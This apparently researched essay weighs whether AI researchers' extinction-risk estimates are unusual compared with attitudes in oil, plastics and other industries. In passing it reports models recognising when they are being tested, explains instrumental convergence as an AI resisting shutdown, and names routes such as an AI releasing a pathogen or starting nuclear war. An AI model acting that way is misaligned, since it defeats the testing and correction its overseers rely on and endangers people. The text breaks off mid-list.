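# How AI researchers' fear of extinction compares with attitudes in other sciences and industries, including oil and plastics

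## The comparison and the terms it uses

Many artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think their technology could end humanity, and they put numbers on the chance. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), surveyed 2,778 of them and got a median answer of 5% on most versions of the question. One way to judge such a number is to compare it with what people in other fields would say about their own work. Presumably most plastics chemists and petroleum engineers would put the chance that their product ends humanity at zero, or so low that the question would seem odd to them. It is much harder to say what the difference between their answers and those of AI researchers would mean.

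Most published versions of the comparison use engineers. Aza Raskin, a critic of the technology industry, asked an interviewer to imagine boarding a plane when half of the engineers who built it see a 10% chance of a fatal crash. The forum post *Video Link* quotes the exchange. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), published as warnings from AI company staff were reaching a mass audience, uses Boeing and a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe for the next generation of aircraft. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses bridges and states that structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years.

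The comparison with oil is rarer. Grace (2023) published the full spread of answers to an earlier round of the survey in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, and a reader commented that it would be fascinating to see the same data for oil and gas. The reader guessed that far fewer people in that industry think their work leads to anything as bad as extinction, "presumably correctly", and that they probably take more blame anyway. Extending the question to plastics is hypothetical.

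In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), a former ExxonMobil risk engineer also compares oil with AI. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI.) By the engineer's very rough account, the highest yearly risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts from a single source is a 1 in 10,000 chance of one death. The AI researchers' figure of 5% to 10% is at least 500 times higher, and it refers to the death of everyone. The engineer concedes that the AI figure covers a whole field, while the refinery figure covers one year's risk from one source. The refinery figure also measures how much risk an industry will tolerate, which doesn't show whether anyone at the refinery believes oil threatens human survival.

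### Extinction, disempowerment and catastrophe

Extinction means that every human dies. A team at RAND, an American policy research institute, used that definition when it studied how AI might kill everyone. One of its members explained in Scientific American that a global catastrophe or the collapse of society would not count as extinction, but an engineered disease that reached every island, bunker and submarine crew would.

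Disempowerment is humanity's permanent and severe loss of control over its future. For example, AI systems might run the armies and the economy, with no person or government ever able to overrule them again, even if everybody were still alive. Surveys often count disempowerment together with extinction. Grace and colleagues asked some of their respondents about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", so an answer of 5% need not mean a 5% chance that everyone dies. The combined wording is also hard to apply to other industries. A plastics chemist could make sense of a question about extinction, but plastics have no obvious way of taking control from humans.

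The informal term p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes extinction or a similar disaster, is even looser. Some people mean literal extinction, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%. That description covers more than extinction, but people who quote the number often leave it out.

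A catastrophe, as distinct from extinction, kills or ruins people on a huge scale but leaves survivors. The Second World War was among the worst things people have ever done to each other. It killed about 60 million people, a figure the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* companion takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so the war killed roughly one person in forty and came nowhere near ending the species.

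The gap between the two is wide because extinction requires killing everyone, including people in remote places with their own food, before any survivors can recover. A harm that builds up over decades usually gives people time to notice it, move away from it or pass laws against it. Even if those responses fail and the harm is terrible, it can still fall far short of killing everyone. AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that nuclear war ends humanity within a century at about one in 1,000, and the chance for climate change at about the same. He does not rule out that either could kill billions.

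Suppose a product kills four million people every year for a century. The total is 400 million deaths, but billions of people remain alive. Now suppose a technology has a 5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive and a 95% chance of killing nobody. Its expected toll, the probability multiplied by the deaths, is also 400 million. The two are equally bad by that measure, yet a chemist at the company that makes the product could truthfully put its extinction risk at zero. A low estimate of extinction risk from the plastics or oil industry would therefore not show that its products are safe.

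The tie holds only if we count just the people now alive, because extinction also rules out everyone who would have lived later. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* cites an analysis that puts the number of possible future people somewhere between 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>54</sup>. These estimates span forty-one orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to rely on, but they explain why some people regard extinction as a different kind of loss from even the largest catastrophe.

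### Who bears the harm and who judges it

Economists call a harm an externality when it falls on people outside the transaction that causes it. When a driver buys gasoline from an oil company, for example, a family living beside the refinery breathes the fumes without having taken part in the sale. Much of the harm that critics attribute to oil and plastics has this form, which gives people in those industries a familiar reason to ignore it, since it falls on others. Extinction would be an externality on the largest possible scale, but it would also kill the sellers. This is part of why outsiders find it so hard to reconcile AI researchers' estimates of the risk with their choice of job.

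An insider is someone whose work or income depends on the technology being judged, such as Thomas Midgley, the chemist who developed leaded gasoline. A domain expert is someone who studies a hazard, whether or not they help create it. For example, a climate scientist studies how burning oil affects the atmosphere but doesn't sell oil.

In oil, the people who make the product and the people who study its harms are mostly different. A petroleum engineer knows how to get crude out of the ground, but may know little about ice sheets. In AI the roles partly overlap, because much of the work on how AI systems might go wrong happens inside the companies that build them. But Grace and colleagues say their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting. So it is not obvious whether to compare an AI researcher with a refinery engineer or with a scientist who measures carbon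 dioxide.

### The 2023 statement on extinction risk

The contrast became public on May 30, 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ...". The organizers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let people who held them see how many others did.

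Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals had signed the statement by the day of its release. An open letter that March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems had gathered over 1,000 signatures. The new statement stood out for the prominence of the insiders who signed it. They included the heads of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did both researchers who wrote the standard AI textbook.

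People outside AI also signed the statement. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentions philosophers, economists, professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology, and a former president of Estonia. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, and the climate campaigner Bill McKibben both signed. Unlike Altman, these outsiders had no AI product to sell, but most had no special knowledge of AI either. The release also notes that leaders from Meta, a large AI developer, had not signed.

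The sentence commits its signatories to less than people often suppose. It proposes no remedy. It also gives no probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% and someone who thinks it is 50% could both sign in good conscience. The press release's headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", but the signatories had agreed only that the two belong on the same list of priorities. Because signing was voluntary, the list of signatories cannot show what share of the field agrees.

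### Belief, public speech and danger

Arguments that compare AI with other industries tend to confuse what people in a field believe, what they say in public, and how dangerous the field is. Any of these can differ from the others. Midgley insisted that his lead additive was safe while it was poisoning him, and the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* companion counts him among scientists who had deluded themselves. If so, he believed what he said in public, and he was wrong. The companion suggests that Altman, by contrast, may not have believed what he said when he remarked, before co-founding OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world but that there would be great companies in the meantime. It speculates that people who talk this way have heard the arguments and want to sound serious, but don't really expect their friends and families to die. This is a guess about someone else's mind,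 but it shows why a quotation is weak evidence of belief.

Anonymous surveys are better evidence of what researchers believe, though the answers depend on the question. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a University College London team asked more than 4,000 researchers, in an open question, what worried them most about AI. The team's answer to the question in the title is that the survey "suggests not". This can be consistent with surveys that ask for a probability, since a person may put 5% on extinction and still worry more about something else. Researchers may also see risks in the field without seeing them in their own work. One reader of Grace's post objected that most machine learning researchers do not think their own projects are dangerous, and that most of them are correct.

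Neither kind of survey measures danger. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds that AI kills everyone, and Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, calls such numbers wild guesses and gut feeling. Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI authors, claims less for it than her critics tend to assume. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, she treats the answers as rough estimates that refute one specific idea, that nobody who works in AI is worried.

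The table shows what kind of evidence exists for each of the three fields. "Measured" means there has been a systematic survey or count, "documented" means a public record exists, "judged" means there are only personal estimates, and "open" means people make the comparison without a figure.

| Field | What people in it believe about extinction | What they say in public | How dangerous it is |
|---|---|---|---|
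| AI | Measured: median of 5% on most wordings, with disempowerment often included (Grace and colleagues) | Documented: the 2023 statement, and executives on the record | Extinction: judged, with estimates far apart |
| Oil | Open: one reader's guess that few expect extinction | Documented: company reports, advertising, testimony | Everyday harms: measured in part. Extinction: judged, as in Ord's one in 1,000 for climate change as a whole |
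| Plastics | Open: a hypothetical | Documented: company and trade-group statements | Everyday harms: measured in part. Extinction: open |

The first cell in the oil row matters most to the comparison, and people who make the comparison fill it by assumption. The assumption is probably sound, since it would be surprising if petroleum engineers put the chance of human extinction from oil at 5%. But even a confirmed estimate of zero would fill only the first column, and drawing a conclusion about the last column from it would require an argument.

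### Three readings of the contrast

One reading is that the contrast is evidence of danger, because the people who know AI best are afraid of it and say so despite some harm to their own interests. On this reading, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic was right to write that "no other human activity poses this level of danger".

A second reading is that the comparison is between unlike things. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Tim van Erven, a researcher who regretted taking the survey, calls the source of the AI figures "baseless speculation about human extinction." The harms of oil and plastics, by contrast, are slow, ordinary and partly countable.

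The third is that the contrast reflects the interests of AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that these companies flood the debate with potential future risks, whereas most businesses under threat in the last century cast doubt on present ones.

These readings address different questions. The first depends on belief being a guide to danger, the second is that no one has measured comparable beliefs, and the third is mainly about public speech. Someone could accept both the first and the third, since a company can profit from a true warning.

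## The view that AI researchers' fear is unusual and counts as evidence

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, argued from a 2022 survey of 738 AI researchers that their fear is unusual and counts as evidence. According to *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* companion, 48% of them gave at least a 10% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. The contributor thought this "much higher than the corresponding sample in any other field", and proposed testing it by asking whether nearly half of the people who work in green technology would say that climate change has a 10% chance of killing a billion people.

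The test should be easy for climate change to pass. People who build wind turbines gain when the public takes the climate seriously, so they have some reason to overstate the danger, and a billion deaths is far short of extinction. If even they would answer no, the AI figures look unusual. But the contributor was asking a question and had no survey of green-technology workers to answer it. Petroleum engineers would also be a closer match, because most AI researchers help to build the thing they are judging, while green-technology workers sell a remedy for the hazard.

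Staff at AI companies have made the claim more bluntly. When Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that senior people sound calmer in the press than in private. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes two colleagues who backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

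Katja Grace makes a much weaker claim. She uses her surveys only to refute the idea that nobody in AI is worried, and a few worried researchers are enough to do that. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that this idea, if true, would have given the public a strong reason to feel reassured, and she thinks the survey answers call for urgent and more careful analysis. Losing that reassurance doesn't necessarily give the public much reason for fear.

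### The argument in premises

The stronger argument goes like this:

1. People who work on AI know the technology better than outsiders do.
2. They gain from its good name, through their pay, shares and standing.
3. They still report a substantial chance that it will end or permanently disempower humanity.
4. People who work on other technologies report nothing like this about their own.
5. So the AI researchers' reports are evidence that AI is unusually dangerous.

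The conclusion is only that we should worry more after hearing the reports than we did before, so someone can accept it and still think the researchers' numbers are badly wrong. How much more we should worry is a question about probability.

### How far a warning should move us

Bayes' rule gives the answer in principle. In its odds form, it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

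The prior odds are the odds we would have given that the danger is real before hearing the warning, and the posterior odds are those we should give afterward. The likelihood ratio is the chance of hearing the warning if the danger is real, divided by the chance of hearing it if the danger is not real.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose you start out 2% confident that AI seriously threatens human survival, which is odds of 1 to 49. If the warning is ten times likelier when the danger is real, the odds become 10 to 49, and your confidence rises to about 17%. If the warning is only twice as likely, the odds become 2 to 49, or about 4%. Two people can therefore share a starting point, hear the same warning and end up far apart, because they disagree about the likelihood ratio. (The 17% is the chance that the threat is serious. The chance of extinction would be lower, since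 people might avert a serious threat.)

A statement against interest, a claim that would harm the speaker if believed, gets extra weight because people are less likely to make one when it's false. Suppose half of all insiders would speak up about a real danger. If speaking up harms them, perhaps only 5% would do so when there was no real danger, so a warning would be 10 times as likely when the danger is real. But if warnings also bring attention, funding or status, perhaps 25% would, so a warning would be only twice as likely when the danger is real. None of these insiders need be lying, because rewards make it easier to sincerely believe in a danger that isn't there.

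Counting warnings can mislead too. Two independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 10, would raise an estimate of 2% to about 67%. If the second person got the idea from the first, the estimate should stay close to the 17% that one warning supports. AI researchers do share sources. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the software engineer Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky has been publishing papers on the subject since at least 2008. Goedecke takes this as proof of sincerity, though he finds the danger itself "too silly to credit". He is probably right about sincerity, since nobody was selling chatbots in 2008. But the belief is older than the systems it is now about, so it can't rest only on what insiders have seen in the laboratory.

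### Testing the premises

Insiders know things that outsiders don't. They work with models before release, and Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that models recognizing when they are being tested is "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". But knowing how to build a system doesn't mean knowing what it will do to the world. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* notes that developers make AI systems by repeatedly adjusting random ones toward the behavior they want, and so don't understand the mechanisms that result. This lack of understanding is a reason for caution, but it also makes developers less of an authority on what happens next.

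The same list includes expert opinion as an argument, but objects that no relevant group has shown skill at forecasting speculative events more than five years ahead. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* was harsher, writing that AI experts had performed "pretty terribly" and had mostly dismissed the idea of human-level AI. If so, they underestimated how far AI would get, which is not very reassuring. A bigger problem for the premise is that survey respondents who had barely thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which makes it hard to attribute the estimate to expertise. The premise needs support from comparisons between AI researchers and people who have a record of good forecasts or who study other hazards for a living.

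Insiders appear to gain from AI's good name. Anthropic has asked job candidates how they would feel if its stock went to zero, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026). One candidate admitted they would be unhappy and reported that the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But it is unclear whether a warning about extinction hurts a company's good name. Hubinger's post came weeks before a stock offering that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and Axios found that people saw it as either a communications disaster or calculated fear marketing. The post was a statement against interest only if it was a communications disaster. It may have harmed Anthropic's interests, since David Sacks, who chairs the president's science and technology council, soon wrote that the offering must wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers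 back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

Coxon himself gave up money to leave Anthropic, which is good evidence that he meant his warning. He left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and said he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up" the company's valuation. He still has equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, but a warning that damaged the industry would reduce the value of that too. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a post about a philosopher's move to the company, suggested that a warning might be "even more credible" if it goes against the speaker's financial motives. By that logic, an employee who still owns shares is more credible than one who has given them up, provided that warnings lower the value of the shares. This premise therefore depends on whether talk of extinction costs AI companies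 money.

A petition from July 2026 shows how mixed the incentives can be. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI development. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a copy of the list from July 28, shows 267 of the 1,134 signers as anonymous, which suggests that nearly a quarter of them saw a risk in using their names. Yet about three-quarters of the signers worked for Anthropic or OpenAI, and they were not really defying their bosses, since Anthropic's chief executive signed the petition and OpenAI's said that his company had helped with the wording.

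Many insiders do report a substantial risk, but they mean different things by it. In 2023 Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment at OpenAI, gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in that time, neither of which is the same as extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, said that his estimate had risen from about 20% to over 80% in two years. Both men's estimates come from the companion's collection, which quotes only people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, so it can't tell us how common such views are. Axios reports that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and a figure meant that way tells us less than one someone has worked out. Some AI researchers reject the danger entirely. Gary Marcus, who does worry about cyberattacks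 and disinformation, told Business Insider that he knew of no realistic scenario for killing all humans. The claim that many insiders see a substantial risk is only as reliable as the surveys, so it depends on how much the wording affects the answers and on who chose to respond.

AI companies also attract people who were already worried about AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had written about AI takeover for years before joining Anthropic, and he observes that the company already employs a large share of the people who specialize in AI safety. A plastics manufacturer is unlikely to have a department full of people who joined to stop plastics from causing human extinction. Worry among lab staff is therefore partly a result of who applies. This affects the surveys of published researchers less, since only about 10% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human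 machines.

The claim about other fields has the weakest support. The companion calls AI researchers' estimates "completely unprecedented in any technical discipline", but it offers no matching survey of oil or plastics workers. Even if those workers' estimates would be near zero, an absence of warnings is reassuring only where people would have spoken up about a real danger. If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies describes a case where they didn't. For more than two decades, anesthesiologists accepted between 1 and 10 deaths per 10,000 procedures, apparently because that rate was good by the standards of medicine. In the 1980s they adopted a simple set of monitoring standards, and the death rate fell by a factor of a hundred.

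So the contrast could mean that AI is more dangerous, or that people in AI talk about danger more freely. Evidence about what oil company scientists knew and were willing to say would help to decide between these explanations. So would the record of the physicists who built the atomic bomb and the biologists who raised alarms about their own experiments, because it bears on whether people in AI are unusual at all.

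### The precautionary argument

Another argument can rest on much weaker evidence. The companion says that even a 5% chance of killing every human being should cause extreme alarm. It doesn't insist that the numbers are accurate. When the possible loss is this large, a small probability is enough to justify action.

The skeptic in the example above gave the warning a ratio of only 2 and ended up about 4% confident that the threat is serious. If the skeptic also thinks a serious threat has only a one in ten chance of ending in extinction, the chance of extinction is 0.4%, or an expected 32 million deaths in a population of eight billion. A government would spend a lot to prevent a disaster of that size. This argument doesn't depend on a comparison with other industries, so it would hold even if chemists in the plastics business were also afraid.

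The precautionary argument requires a believable route from the technology to the harm, because anyone can claim that something might destroy the world, and no one could act on every such claim. Goedecke thinks the most plausible route is an AI designing and releasing a pathogen, and the next most plausible is an AI setting off a nuclear war. Marcus denies that any route is realistic, and if he is right, the argument fails however many researchers are afraid.

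People who accept the argument can still disagree about how much precaution it justifies. Grace wants serious investigation, and she points out that rushing a technology relies on a guess about the future as much as regulating it does. The July petition asked for the means to slow down later, if that proves necessary. The companion argues that a 5% risk is far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field immediately. Research costs little, so even a small probability is enough to justify it. A shutdown needs a stronger case, and therefore better evidence, because it would give up large benefits and, if only American companies took part, might hand the lead to China.

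### Why the worried do not quit

Goedecke reports that many people who read Coxon's post could not believe that AI researchers think this way. These readers reasoned that anyone who thought their work might kill their own children would stop doing it, so the researchers must be lying or their percentages must not mean much to them.

A few have stopped. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks, and Coxon left Anthropic. Those who stay most often blame the race between developers. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party has reason to do what leaves everyone worse off. The companies might all be safer if they slowed down together, but one that slowed alone would risk falling behind. An employee may therefore think that quitting would change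 who builds the technology but not whether it gets built. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026), Coxon said that Anthropic's staff understand the danger but feel obliged to get there first because they don't trust any rival to behave responsibly. But he also said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", which concedes part of the objection.

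Other insiders hope to steer the outcome. Carlsmith makes this case most fully in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and he took a job helping to decide how Anthropic's AI, Claude, should behave. He argues that a company at the frontier can study frightening behavior in the newest models and share evidence of danger that governments will believe. He prefers an industry with Anthropic in it to one without. But he also writes that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. One reader replied that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic".

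Researchers also hope for enormous benefits. Goedecke writes that many of them believe humanity needs superintelligent AI to survive in the long run, so they see refusing to build it as dangerous too. Carlsmith doesn't think the benefits are enough reason to build it now. He thinks even a selfish person would probably do better to wait a few years while safety research catches up, and that the only viable reason not to wait is that someone else will build it anyway. If he is right, the appeal to benefits depends on competition between developers, and would be much weaker if they could agree to wait.

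The companion mentions a less flattering possibility, though only as part of the story. An engineer might expect disaster, think that resigning would hardly change the odds, and keep earning a six- or seven-figure salary in the meantime. Staying for these reasons is not admirable, but it is consistent with real fear.

For these reasons, staying in the job is poor evidence that someone doesn't believe in the danger. The same reasons also weaken the warnings somewhat. If people can voice the fear and keep their job and salary, they risk little by doing so, and their warning is weaker evidence than one that carries more risk. Carlsmith, Hubinger and Coxon all signed the July petition. Six weeks later Coxon resigned. Hubinger said publicly that Coxon was right about the danger but did not resign.

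## The view that the comparison is unfair

Even if AI researchers' warnings are sincere, their fear is unusual only if people in other fields are less afraid, and nobody has measured that. Critics also say that the comparison picks the wrong professions and treats an unfinished technology like a product that has been in use for a century. Another criticism is that AI researchers may overestimate AI.

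### The missing control group

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023, and other teams have surveyed them too. No known survey has asked petroleum engineers or plastics chemists how likely their products are to end humanity. Without that comparison group, we don't know how much of the AI researchers' median answer of 5% comes from AI and how much comes from being asked such a question.

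Someone who has never thought about the end of the world may write 1% when a form asks for its probability, because zero seems arrogant. Suppose polymer chemists filled in the same form and their median answer was 1%. We might then attribute one percentage point of the AI researchers' 5% to the form and still have four points to explain. If the chemists' median were also 5%, the AI researchers' answer would be almost no evidence about AI.

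The existing surveys don't cover human survival. The closest one for plastics is George Mason University's *Toxicologists' Opinions on Chemical Risk* (2009), which asked members of the Society of Toxicology to rate the health risks of various substances. For oil, Miall and Miall's *Canada-wide survey of earth scientists* questioned 355 people, more than half of them in industry, about the state of their discipline, fossil fuels and the causes of global warming. *The Consensus on the Consensus* also collected earth scientists' opinions on climate change.

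The best reply is that anyone can guess which field's researchers are more afraid. But the argument from AI researchers' fear also depends on how large the difference is, and a guess helps much less with that. A survey would be cheap to run. Someone could send the AI questions to people who publish on polymers and petroleum engineering, changing only the name of the technology.

### Choosing the right counterpart

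Critics often complain that AI surveys mix the people who build AI with the people who criticize it. The surveys do mix them, but builders seem to dominate. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that even the enlarged 2023 survey left out the leading conferences on AI ethics. Most AI researchers may not know the arguments for extinction very well either. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026), a secondhand account of survey results, puts the share who had heard of instrumental convergence at only 21%. (Instrumental convergence is the idea that an AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and resist shutdown.)

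The typical respondent publishes research on machine learning, and it isn't obvious who their counterpart in oil or plastics would be.

A refinery engineer is a poor match for an AI researcher. The engineer runs a known process and is an expert on fires, leaks and explosions, so an estimate of zero risk of extinction would mostly reflect the dangers of refineries. The closest equivalent in AI is someone who keeps a chatbot's servers running. Comparing refinery engineers with AI researchers probably gives the largest contrast, but it is the least informative comparison.

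A polymer chemist is a much closer comparison for a machine learning author, since both invent things, publish papers about them and have a stake in their field's reputation. But a low estimate of risk from chemists could partly reflect a habit of defending their field. A chemist writing for McGill University says that nobody knows the potential harm of some chemicals better than chemists do, and also admits that chemists sometimes take an uninformed attack on a chemical as an attack on their profession and respond with a vigorous rebuttal.

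Climate scientists are more comparable to AI safety researchers than to machine learning authors. Both climate scientists and safety researchers chose to spend their careers on a danger, so both fields probably attract people who were already worried about it. Comparing climate scientists with machine learning authors would make AI look less unusual, since climate scientists are publicly alarmed too, although few of them predict extinction.

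Of the four, we have relevant numbers on plastics only for the toxicologist. George Mason University contacted 3,562 toxicologists, and 937 answered every question. Only 11% rated phthalates, which make plastic flexible, as a high risk to health at current levels of exposure. For bisphenol A, which hardens plastic, it was 9%, and for Teflon 3%, compared with 89% for smoking tobacco. Most of those with an opinion thought environmental groups such as Greenpeace overstated chemical risks, but 57% of those who rated the American Chemistry Council, an industry group, thought it understated them.

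These answers are from 2009, cover a handful of substances, and concern health rather than extinction. Still, they suggest that the contrast with AI remains when we ask people who study harm for a living. If anything it grows, because toxicologists were calmer than the press about plastics, while AI safety researchers seem to be more worried than the people who build AI. To learn whether AI's builders are more afraid than other builders, we would need to ask polymer chemists rather than toxicologists.

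### A future technology and an old product

Toxicologists can measure how much bisphenol A people absorb, but nobody can run tests on a superintelligence. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that this leaves the extinction estimates without any basis. They say that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic with past cases or a reliable theory. A car insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers who study asteroids have both past cases and theory. They can work out how often large impacts should occur from the thousands of small ones they have seen, and they can use data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests.

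Researchers have no record of smaller AI takeovers from which to extrapolate the risk of extinction. People have tried to use the industrial revolution and animal extinctions instead, but Narayanan and Kapoor think neither is evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control of it. They call the remaining estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

One reader of their essay pointed out another difference between AI and oil. A climate scientist can estimate what will happen if nobody tries to cut emissions. AI has no equivalent baseline, because companies try to make their systems controllable as a normal part of making a good product. Two researchers who answer 5% and 20% might therefore share the same view of the technology but have different expectations of how hard companies will try to control it.

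Others doubt that dangerous systems are close. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, point out that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations. An AI that killed us would cut off its own supplies unless machines already did all of this work. They expect such an economy to take a long time to develop, with many points at which people could see the danger and step in. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, similarly argues that although some AI systems can already improve parts of the machinery that trains them, this is far from a process of self-improvement that keeps accelerating without human help.

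Hickman replies in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that many of the most serious risks lack a clear reference class, and that we have to judge them anyway. Hickman works for Metaculus, a site where people forecast world events, and gives the example of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on the site put the chance at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 45% in late January. It rose to 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran an article headlined "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24. This is good evidence that judgment can work for unusual events. But countries have invaded their neighbors many times, and the forecasters found out within weeks whether they were right.

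*AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) tries to build the reference classes that AI supposedly lacks. It uses several of them to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070, with results ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The highest estimate is about 1,700 times the lowest, which tends to support the complaint about precision. The average is between 0.03% and 4%, depending on the method. The paper also estimates a 5% to 60% chance that AI would control the resources humans control today, so by these estimates disempowerment is a much bigger risk than extinction.

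I think these estimates are weak evidence, but that is a reason to be unsure about the risk rather than to think it is low.

The same goes for the early days of oil. A driller in 1860 who wondered whether oil could change the planet's climate would have had no record to consult, and would probably have said no. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. One reader raised the related objection that if nobody can forecast that risk, it is hard to see how they can know which policies would raise it.

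### Whether AI researchers overrate AI

Narayanan and Kapoor say that one of the main reasons people become AI researchers is the belief that AI can change the world, and that colleagues then reinforce this belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can easily come to fear it as well as hope for great things from it.

The 2022 survey fits this explanation. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (Sundin, 2023) points out that the 559 people who answered a question about the long-run effects of human-level AI gave, on average, a 24% chance to an extremely good outcome and 14% to an extremely bad one. Together, the two extremes received 38% of the probability. But level-headed people working on a technology that really is powerful might give the same answers.

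One way to test whether AI experts overrate their field is to compare their forecasts with those of outsiders. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting other events, put it at 0.38%. The gap could arise because AI experts overrate their field or because superforecasters don't know enough about AI.

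Another way is to check whether AI has turned out to be as powerful as its researchers expected. Klainerman thinks that people in AI treat superintelligence partly as "a cool doomsday scenario to scare all of us with". But his essay describes how OpenAI used as many as 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. After results like that, it is harder to attribute the researchers' high opinion of AI to vanity. They could still be wrong about extinction, because being able to solve equations is very different from being able to kill everyone.

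Self-importance may make people exaggerate a technology's effects, but it also doesn't explain why AI researchers fear extinction in particular. Petroleum engineers could fairly say that the modern world runs on their product, yet they don't seem to conclude that it will end humanity.

### The airplane analogy

All of these objections apply to the best-known version of the comparison, which likens AI to a plane that half its engineers give a 10% chance of crashing. Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) used it in the New York Times, in *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, and it also appears in a talk about AI transcribed by The Singju Post.

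The essay gives the impression that over 700 researchers answered the question about extinction. Sundin found that only 162 did, and that 81 of them put the chance at 10% or more. The respondents had published papers at one of two machine learning conferences, which is not equivalent to having built the plane in the essay's comparison. Sundin's main objection is that there is no plane yet, nor a blueprint for one. He writes that asking AI researchers about superintelligence is like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet.

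Aircraft engineers have a long record of failures, which AI researchers lack. *Ice, Confusion, and the 38,000 Foot Crash* (Means, 2024) cites research that estimates the odds of dying on a given flight between 2018 and 2022 at 1 in 13.7 million. A 10% chance of death would be over a million times higher. The record can also show that a crash rate that sounds fairly safe is too high. Columbia University's *Airliner Crashes that Shouldn't Have Happened* gives the example of an airliner that crashes once in 300,000 takeoffs. Each plane takes off about 1,000 times a year, so an airline with 300 of them would lose one every year.

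Extinction forecasts get no such correction. Narayanan and Kapoor show how bad the problem is by imagining two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other never goes below 1%, and so gives 1% even to a one-in-a-million disaster. To see how long it would take to tell them apart, call the 1% floor ε and suppose that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1:

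- The forecasters disagree on only a fraction ε of events.
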